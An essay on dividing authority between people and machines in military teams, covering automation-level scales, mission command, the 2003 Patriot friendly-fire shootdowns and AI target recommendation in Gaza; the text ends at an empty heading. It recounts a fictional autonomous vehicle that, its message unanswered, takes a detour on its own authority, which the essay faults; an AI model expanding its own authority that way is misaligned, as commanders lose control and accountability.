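# Control Allocation in Mixed Human-Machine Military Teams

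## How authority is divided between people and machines

Control allocation is the division of decisions and actions between the people and machines in a team. Armed forces must make this division whenever a soldier, a robot and software share a task. Suppose a platoon has to cross a road that may be mined. A tracked robot can drive ahead with a detector, software can interpret the signal, and a soldier can look at the result and decide whether the platoon crosses. Someone must decide beforehand who picks the robot's route, whose judgement counts when the signal is doubtful, and who can call the robot back.

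Armies have to decide how to divide authority between people and machines more often than they did a few years ago. *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, reported that the U.S. Army revised its main operations manual in March 2025 and now expects units to make contact with the enemy through sensors, uncrewed systems or the smallest element possible. AI software is also spreading through headquarters. In *Army leaders*, a July 2026 press release, the U.S. Army said it was ready to issue Next Generation Command and Control across the force. Every level, from the single soldier to the corps, can run AI tools on this data system.

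Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When*, a study for the Swiss defence department, trace the trend toward human-machine teams partly to losses. Ukraine was reportedly losing more than 10,000 drones a month, and armies facing such losses want cheap machines to send where soldiers would die. They also want machines that can operate on their own, because the enemy jams radio links. The study objects to the word "team", however, because it holds that real teammates share a picture of the situation, communicate in both directions and swap tasks as circumstances change. By that standard, image-recognition software that spots artillery targets for a drone operator is a tool rather than a teammate. Most military writers use "team" more loosely, for any working combination of people and capable machines. Control allocation matters under either definition, since even a tool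 can make a decision that its user would otherwise make.

### Command, control and the loop

*Mission Command* (2019), a U.S. Army doctrine manual, uses "command and control" to mean the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over assigned forces. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) follow in *Meaningful Human Command*, separates the two terms. Command involves responsibility, authority and accountability, as well as making decisions and leading. Control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders.

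In mixed teams, command is the authority to set a mission and its limits, together with responsibility for the outcome. Control means directing how a task is carried out, moment by moment or step by step. A lieutenant exercises command by ordering a road cleared by noon and forbidding any explosion near the school beside it, while the person or program that steers a road-clearing robot around a crater exercises control. The lieutenant can hand control to a sergeant or a program but must still answer for the result. A program cannot take over command in this full sense because nobody can hold it to account.

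Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without further instructions from a person. The U.S. Department of Defense applies a version of this test to weapons in Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, which defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition does not depend on sophistication, so it includes a simple device that picks and attacks its own target but excludes a robot that finds its own way through a forest and needs a soldier to aim and fire its gun. Autonomy therefore varies by task, and one robot may have a great deal of it in driving and none in shooting.

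Under remote control, or teleoperation, a person steers the machine continuously over a radio, satellite or cable link. Supervisory control covers the wide range between teleoperation and autonomy. The machine acts by itself for short periods and in restricted conditions, while a person watches it, reprograms it occasionally, and takes over when necessary.

Military writers describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop can only intervene to stop it. A person out of the loop has no part in the action once the system is running. These labels are useful but rather coarse, and engineers had developed finer ones decades before the military adopted these.

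### Dividing a task by ability

The engineering tradition of dividing work between people and machines begins with air traffic control. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how a future air traffic control system should divide that work. It included a one-page list of eleven statements about what people did better and what machines did better. This "Fitts list" has circulated ever since.

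| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
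| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

Taken literally, the Fitts list means automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people, but Fitts and his co-authors added caveats. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do, and they knew that cost, training and the upkeep of human skills would also matter. Later researchers still criticised the list, and *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) collects their objections. They objected that there are tasks people and machines do equally well and tasks neither does well, and that the list leaves out fatigue, motivation and the surrounding organisation. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, the most radical critics, rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths. They argued that giving a job to a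 computer changes what the people around it have to do and creates new ways for them to fail, rather than simply replacing a human weakness.

De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as an approximation that captures the main regularity of automation, which is that engineers automate tasks where the machine outperforms the person. This holds for much of industry but is less true of armies, which also use machines to keep soldiers out of danger, a reason the list ignores. A trained soldier with a hand-held probe may well find buried mines more reliably than a robot does, but the army will still send the robot.

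AI has revived the question of which tasks people and machines each do better. Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, uses the example of software that detects improvised bombs. The software is easiest to train on poorly hidden bombs, and it will then score well on tests while finding mostly bombs that soldiers would have seen anyway. A program that finds far fewer bombs might be more useful to the patrol if it finds the ones that people miss. Ryseff, an analyst at the research institute RAND, concludes that developers should measure how well people and software perform together. His argument is sound, and it does not depend on how capable AI becomes.

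He also argues that people will always be the dominant partner, because only they understand why a war is worth fighting and which objectives matter. This is partly a forecast about machines, so Fitts's warning applies to it. The 1951 list assigned pattern perception to people, but image-recognition software now does that work over battlefields every day. Responsibility is a better reason for people to keep setting the goals, because it does not shift when the software improves.

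### Ten levels and four functions

The Fitts list sorts whole tasks into two bins. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, needed something more gradual. They were studying remotely operated underwater vehicles, whose operators struggled with murky water, clumsy mechanical arms, and delay and noise in the signal. Fully independent robots were beyond the engineering of the day, so they looked at ways to add modest computer help while a person kept the planning and the larger decisions. Their scale runs from no help to no person. Engineers usually cite it in a condensed form:

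| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
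| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects the event for reporting |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

Levels 1 to 5 keep a person in the loop, and level 6 puts the person on it. From level 7 upward, the machine has started or finished the action before anyone hears of it, and whether the person is still on the loop depends on whether the action can be stopped or reversed. A supervisor can turn back a robot that has taken a wrong road, but not a shell that has been fired.

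A single level of automation describes most machines poorly because they do several jobs at once. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split any task into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting.

For example, an army engineer might supervise a mine-clearing robot from behind cover. The robot gathers information at level 7, choosing where to sweep with radar and a metal detector and reporting each strip when it has finished. Analysis is at level 4, because the software gives each buried object one label, "anti-tank mine" or "scrap metal", and the engineer can check the raw signal and disagree. The decision is at level 3, because the software narrows the options to a couple, such as blowing the object up in place or marking a way around it, and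 the engineer picks one. Placing the explosive is at level 1, because the engineer steers the robot's arm by remote control throughout.

No single level of automation describes this robot, and an average of its four levels would mislead. The engineer makes every decision about the mines on the screen, but cannot decide about a mine the robot misses because the ground is too soft for its tracks, or a plastic mine the software labels as a stone. A high level of automation early in the chain therefore limits what a person can decide later, however firmly the rules reserve the decision for that person.

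Parasuraman and colleagues proposed tests for choosing the levels of automation. Designers should first ask how a level affects the performance of the people involved, since automation changes their work as well as reducing it. They should then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. These tests conflict for the mine-clearing robot. More automation of the arm would let the engineer rest or watch for snipers, but it would also have the machine handle explosives when it may have misidentified the object.

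The division described so far is fixed, with designers setting each level before the robot leaves the factory. The engineer William Rouse asked in 1994 why a task should belong strictly to one performer when either could do it acceptably. Under an adjustable division, a person changes the levels during the task. For example, a combat engineer who comes under fire and has no hands free can tell the robot to place the next charge alone. Under an adaptive division, the system itself changes the levels. Some fighter aircraft carry software that takes the controls when it calculates that the pilot is about to hit the ground, pulls the aircraft up, and returns control to the pilot.

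Adaptive systems suit emergencies that leave a person no time to ask for help, but they raise the problem of who may reassign authority. Handing a task back to a person is also difficult. When a computer returns control of a robot arm to its operator, the position of the operator's lever may not match that of the arm, and someone has to align the two before work can continue. Similarly, a person who takes over a fast-moving situation has to bring their understanding of it up to date.

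### Mission command

Armies had a method for delegating long before they had computers. In mission command, a commander sets the purpose and limits of a task and lets the subordinate choose the method. The U.S. Army traces it to Prussia, where reformers concluded after their defeat by Napoleon at Jena that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. This led to *Auftragstaktik*, a system in which a commander gave a subordinate a goal, resources and a deadline, and the subordinate planned the rest. Officers were expected to act on what they saw, even against earlier directives, so long as they served the commander's purpose. The German army wrote the method into its drill regulations in 1888.

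American field regulations of 1905 warned against detailed instructions when orders take a long time to arrive and the situation may change on the way. Such orders were to stress the objective and "leave open the means to be employed". This reasoning also fits robots, because an operator whose radio link is jammed is in much the same position as a commander whose orders travel slowly.

Hepworth and colleagues want to extend mission command to machines, partly because continuous control requires a constant link, which an enemy will attack. Continuous control also slows the machine to the speed of the person, which removes much of the reason for having it. Delegation might raise the fan-out, the number of robots one person can direct at once. Their proposal, "meaningful human command", would replace the better-known standard of "meaningful human control" over weapons.

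To assess how far a machine can be a subordinate, Hepworth and colleagues compared the principles of mission command in NATO and five national forces with an earlier assessment of what machines can do. They found that machines could meet the principles of competence and risk acceptance. In simple situations, machines could also share understanding, grasp a commander's intent, follow broad orders and use initiative, but it was doubtful that they could do so in complicated ones. Machines could not meet the principle of mutual trust, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine cannot trust the commander in return. The comparison should examine risk more closely, because a machine can calculate a risk but the soldiers around it bear the consequences.

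The proposal includes a fictional case. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy missiles rule out a helicopter. The commander loads the casualty onto an autonomous ground vehicle, which offers three routes, and chooses the partly covered one. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed and to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. Dust on the trail slows the vehicle, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and it only reports the change. A fallen tree then blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a recommendation, but the message fails in a dead zone, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander's approval arrives partway through the detour.

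Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's detour as mission command working as it would between people. The outcome favors the vehicle, since the patient stays stable and the detour turns out well. The order specified when the vehicle should consult but not what to do if no one replied, and the vehicle responded by expanding its own authority. A human corporal might have done the same, but the commander could have asked the corporal to justify it afterwards, and the corporal could have faced consequences if the patient had died.

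### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the decision-making power that rules or orders give a person or system. Effective authority is the practical ability to change what happens, given the time, information and skill available. While the vehicle was in the dead zone, the commander had formal authority to refuse the detour but no way to do so. Most of the trouble in mixed teams starts when a person or system has one kind of authority without the other.

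*Supervisory Control Systems*, a chapter in the U.S. National Research Council's 1983 review of human factors research, reported that automation was creating jobs with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. People in these jobs hold full formal authority, but hours of watching a machine work properly prepare them poorly to take over when it fails.

Time is the easiest part of effective authority to measure. A defensive gun at level 6 might, for example, fire eight seconds after an alert unless its supervisor cancels. If the supervisor needs three seconds to read the alert, four to find the object on a camera and three more to decide, the process takes ten seconds, so the supervisor has a formal veto but no time to use it. A longer window would make the veto usable but would also let a real missile come closer. Hepworth and colleagues recognise the same trade-off in human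 control of weapons, where the operator needs enough time to understand and intervene but the military also needs to act fast.

Information and skill are harder to judge from outside. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite reason to doubt it, can keep a supervisor from intervening even when there is time and a means to do so. The common remedy is to have software explain its advice. Ryseff reports that, in repeated experiments, explanations made people more likely to defer to the software without making the team more accurate. People who could not work out the answer themselves took the explanation as a sign of diligence, and those who could did not need it. He recommends that soldiers practise with the machine under realistic conditions until they know where it fails. This seems more promising, though soldiers learn only about the failures that occur in training.

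Software with no formal authority can also gain considerable effective authority. A program that ranks incoming reports determines, in practice, which ones a tired staff officer reads. A team may be formally organised as what Paul Scharre calls a centaur, in which people direct machines, but work day to day more like what Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke call a minotaur, in which AI directs people.

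### Five questions

Five questions are enough to describe how a particular team, from a missile battery to a pair of aircraft, divides its authority.

1. **Who sets the goal?** This is the core of command: the purpose of the task, the limits on it and the acceptable risk. A goal can enter a system months in advance, through the people who wrote its software or chose its settings, and the crew on duty may know little about it.

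2. **Who chooses the action or target?** The answer has to cover whoever draws up the list of options as well as whoever picks from it. At level 3 a person makes the choice, and the software has already discarded everything else.

3. **Who carries it out?** The chooser and the doer are often different. Software may choose a target that a human gunner then fires on, or a person may choose a destination and leave the driving to the robot.

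4. **Who can stop it?** Here the formal answer and the effective one need separate treatment. The orders name a person with the right to stop the system. Whether that person can do so depends on the seconds available, on what the screen shows, and on whether the action is one that anybody can still reverse.

5. **What happens when communication fails?** A machine under remote control simply loses its driver. One with some autonomy may halt, return to its starting point, carry on with its last order or give itself more freedom, and somebody has to choose among these before the link goes down. A robot that halts on the only road blocks the vehicles behind it. One that drives home may lead the enemy there.

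## Patriot missile crews in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is the U.S. Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. In both cases software had labelled the aircraft a missile, and the soldiers at the controls had little time or information to question the label.

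### From radar contact to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control station where the crew sits. The radar detects and tracks an object, and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself. To classify the object, the computer compares its flight with stored criteria and uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The crew also considers outside information, such as reports from battalion headquarters, and checks the object against the rules of engagement. The launch decision follows, and the crew can still abort the missile in flight.

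*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, nothing fires until an operator authorises it, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless an operator halts it, which is level 6. Hesitation by the crew therefore prevents a launch only in semi-automatic mode.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He reports that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot watches lower, busier airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. Early studies found the automatic logic too "brittle" (poor at handling unusual or ambiguous situations) for conventional air threats, and units were initially instructed not to use it.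 In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came too fast for operators to manage each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army came out of the war confident in the mode, then reduced its crews' training and experience.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its display indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. An IFF query received no reply, and the crew had about one minute to decide. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile and the rules allowed the battery to defend itself, so the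 crew fired.

The crew had almost no other information. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and it had no wider picture of the airspace. The battery could send queries in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but it lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The aircrew therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without working IFF.

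The British summary does not name the operating mode, and it describes the launch as the crew's own act. The automation failed earlier, when the computer misidentified a friendly aircraft.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to ready.

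On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 near Karbala on his way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports U.S. Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which entered it as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the fighting, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

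Hawley describes the last step differently. In his account, radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The tactical director either did not know the order would cause a launch in that mode or forgot under pressure. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that uses its own seeker to find its target as it gets close. The seeker found the F/A-18 because there was no ballistic missile to find.

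Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, attributes the interference to Patriot radars that stood close together and followed the same aircraft. Their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If so, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because the two radars had created the error together. An operator would have had to know about the interference to discount the agreement between the batteries.

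Neither Hawley nor The Washington Post says how much time the tactical director had. Judgments of the soldiers' conduct conflict. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley calls the recommendation hindsight, and Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

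### Classification, training and doctrine

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The task force traced the friendly-fire incidents to three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Second, air defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky. Third, Patriot's operating method was largely automatic and relied on crews to trust the software. That method would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine missiles came amid some 41,000 coalition sorties.

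Two losses in 41,000 sorties is a low rate per flight, about one in 20,000. But U.S. Patriot units fired on only eleven targets in the whole campaign, so nearly one target in five was friendly. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles over the same number of friendly flights, the same mistakes would have made up only two of some 900 engagements. How much a crew should trust the label "missile" therefore depends on how many real missiles are likely to be in the air, but the Army had taught its crews to trust it regardless.

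The classification fault is clearest in the Tornado case. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had. Ding adds that operational testing had already shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army did not correct the problem or teach operators about it.

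In training, crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised against generic threats and did not practise spotting false alarms. The British board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Doctrine made both faults more dangerous. The rules let an isolated battery fire in self-defence based only on its own display, and the planners who set the Tornado's route home had not taken the Patriot batteries into account. The standby arrangement, which was supposed to add a human decision, was also a doctrinal fault. It left automatic mode running, so an order to prepare had the same effect as an order to fire.

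Central Command's explanation of the Tornado loss was narrower. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials blamed the aircraft's transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence by the crew. A working transponder would have saved the aircraft, but tighter criteria or a slower crew probably would have too, and the Army controlled both.

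Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, traces the problem further back, to the way the Pentagon buys software. Patriot's main contractor, Raytheon, followed a "waterfall" process, in which engineers fix the requirements at the start and operators try the product near the end, when redesign is no longer practical. Ding argues that even experienced crews could not have reduced the risk much, because the IFF problems left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. His argument is more convincing for the F/A-18 than for the Tornado, where waiting would probably have prevented the shootdown. Waiting was risky, since a real anti-radiation missile would have hit the battery, but a crew that knew how common false alarms were could have judged that risk better.

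Hawley shares Ding's view of procurement but gives more weight to training and expertise. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own forecast, but he sensibly limits the claim, writing that his field can predict what kinds of error an automated system will produce but is very weak at predicting when they will occur or how many there will be.

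### Experiments on automation bias

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory identified two main causes of the shootdowns. One was automation bias in the crews. The other was what Hawley called "undisciplined automation" in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), meaning that designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to monitor the result.

Psychologists had already studied automation bias in the laboratory. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. People without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it made errors of omission, missing events that the aid failed to flag, and errors of commission, following its wrong advice when valid instruments contradicted it.

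The Tornado launch resembles an error of commission, except that nothing on the crew's display contradicted the computer. The number of friendly aircraft nearby and the poor record of IFF were reasons to doubt the computer, but the crew's training had not prepared them to use either.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a task much closer to Patriot's. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most test rounds they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The instructions described the adviser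 as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

Horowitz and Kahn estimated how likely people were to switch their answers after AI advice. The chance was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate background, and 16% among those with the most. They interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. The evidence for bias is weaker than this suggests, because the measure counts switches from wrong answers to right ones as well as the reverse. In practice, the average participant identified only 2.65 of five aircraft, barely better than a coin toss, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

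In the newest experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. To look for bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. Across all these trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and civilians in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice alone, the rates estimated by the researchers' statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

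Cadets were thus about half as likely to be misled, but the reason is unclear. They scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for civilians. The model adjusts for this difference, but it cannot adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which AI chatbots became common.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and they conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The rejection rate is probably much too high. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, but with 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there were only about 519 trials with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer did not reject the advice.

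Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. Relying more on an adviser described this way is sensible if the description is true. The Army had presented Patriot to its crews as a system to trust without question, so soldiers who matched their trust to what they had heard would have trusted it too much. Among other things, the experiment left out incoming missiles and other crews whose reports seem to confirm the mistake. It also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

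### People also shoot their own side

Friendly fire also has causes other than automation. On the day of the Tornado loss, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of U.S. Marines at Nasiriyah. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) lists poor communications and a changed battle plan among the causes, and the investigators found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had. Two days after the Tornado loss, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, killing no one.

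People can also make mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of a crew rejecting a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system. Ding's account suggests that the crew misread the system instead. Aegis had accurate data showing the airliner climbing, but the display did not show the rate of change in altitude. Operators had to work it out by comparing readings taken at different times, and they reported that the aircraft was descending.

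Recent cases of friendly fire are easy to find. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, and Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators found a series of missteps, rushed training and failed equipment. In March 2026 U.S. Central Command announced a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait involving three F-15s, whose pilots were safe.

These cases show that removing the automation would not end friendly fire. They cannot show which arrangement is safer, because a list of accidents leaves out the times when crews got it right. A fair comparison would give crews the same mixture of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles in manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes, and count both the missiles let through and the friendly aircraft shot down in each. It would report ballistic missiles separately, since these often leave too little time for a person to approve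 each step. Patriot's nine successes count in favor of the automation. The Tornado shootdown is a different kind of problem, because the crew had a minute to think.

After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without specific permission, even in self-defence. The units launched nothing more during the campaign, but no more ballistic missiles arrived either, so the war did not test how the restriction would affect defence against them.

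### What the Army changed

The Air Force still held the authority over Patriot launches in 2017, when Hawley wrote his account. The Army also replaced the improvised standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent before Patriot engages a track, which moves the system back from level 6 to level 5. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) also lists satellite radio for battalion command posts, to improve their link to the authorities that identify aircraft and approve engagements, and software that classifies objects more accurately. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

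Training changed less. Instructors now include incidents like those of 2003 and teach operators to question the system's classification before accepting it. But courses did not get much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley's team got good results from a demonstration course built on deliberate practice with difficult cases. Units acquired some of the equipment, but the Army did not adopt the teaching method. In later tests of software upgrades, errors like those of 2003 recurred, especially when events departed from the script. Requiring an operator's consent is a weak safeguard in these conditions, since Hawley considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

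### The five questions

1. **Who sets the goal?** Senior commanders gave Patriot the task of stopping ballistic missiles, with permission to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The engineers who wrote the classification criteria also set part of the goal, because they decided in advance what would count as a threat.

2. **Who chooses the action or target?** Formally the crew did, within the rules of engagement. In effect the software chose, since the crew saw a symbol for a missile and had little with which to question it.

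3. **Who carries it out?** The crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 the computer launched, and the interceptor's own seeker then settled on an aircraft that nobody had selected.

4. **Who can stop it?** Operators could refuse or halt a launch, and could abort a missile in flight. The Tornado crew had a minute to use this power and no information that would have prompted them to do so. The Air Force has since held a veto, but for ballistic missiles there is often too little time to ask it for permission.

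5. **What happens when communication fails?** In 2003 every failure pushed toward firing. The battery that shot down the Tornado could reach headquarters only by relay through a neighbouring battery, yet it kept its right to shoot in self-defence, and the computer treated a silent transponder as a sign of an enemy. The Air Force's restriction reversed the default, so that a battery without permission must hold its fire. This protects friendly pilots and leaves the troops below exposed if a real missile arrives while the link is down.

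## Human approval of targets proposed by software

A Patriot crew has to decide quickly because a real missile would hit within a minute or so. An officer who approves targets for air strikes often has longer. A rocket launcher may drive away, but a tunnel will still be there in an hour, so the time available to check it depends largely on how many strikes headquarters wants. Software that proposes targets lets headquarters ask for far more of them, even where the rules still require a person to approve each one.

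### From data to a list of targets

Target-recommendation software uses data that armed forces already collect, such as intercepted calls, phone locations, satellite images and social media contacts. It looks for patterns associated with enemy activity and scores each candidate, which may be a building or a person. Officers set a threshold, and the candidates above it form a ranked list. An analyst approves or rejects each entry, and a commander decides whether to strike. The choice of target is at level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the software suggests and a person decides. Analysis is much more automated, because nobody could read all the data behind thousands of scores.

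Israel's military has two well-known systems of this kind. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender scores people. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". Engineers give the program records of people whom the military already links to armed groups, along with many more records that carry no label. The program finds features that distinguish the first group and searches for them in the other records. Such features could include sharing a chat group with a suspect or often changing phones and addresses, which civilians in a war zone also do. Because no records are labelled as civilian, the engineers cannot count false alarms directly, and someone has to check a sample of the results by hand.

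The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that analysts had previously needed at least two independent sources for each target, and that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day, more than 700 times the earlier rate.

### Lavender

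+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call, drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza. They said the Lavender software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people. In earlier wars the Israeli military had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a long review of each case. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank, and analysts could not research so many people one by one.

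About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found 90% correct. The military then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying evidence. An officer whom the magazine calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant and checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell from a voice. The armed groups had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. called himself "a stamp of approval". The military still limited expected civilian deaths, but two officers put the limit at 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

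B.'s check for a male voice could catch few of the errors that the military expected. He said that most mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

The 90% figure also held only for the threshold in force when staff took the sample. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when targets ran short. In an invented example, a threshold of 90 yields 10,000 names, 9,000 of them correct. Lowering it to 80 adds 5,000 people who resemble known militants less closely, of whom 3,000 are correctly identified. The whole list is then 80% correct, but the added names are only 60% correct. The figure also depends on definitions. The sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing, and one source said that the training data had included civil defence workers.

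The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian in a statement that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. The IDF described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that the database was a list of people cleared for attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

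The Israeli army's denial that it uses any predictive system is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine-learning tool for finding new terrorists and said his team ranked the results and set the threshold. The army's description of its directives may well be accurate, but an army can require an independent check and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it.

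The Washington Post's account falls between the two. Its sources said vetting took between three minutes and five hours. At the start of the war the military cut the human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, and at times soldiers confirmed only that the target was male, or confirmed nothing. Practice probably varied with the unit, the week and the rank of the target. One of +972 Magazine's officers said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with others' claim that the blanket approval came about two weeks into the war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, warned that nobody can fully verify such reports without access to the systems, but judged that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

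### How pace moves authority

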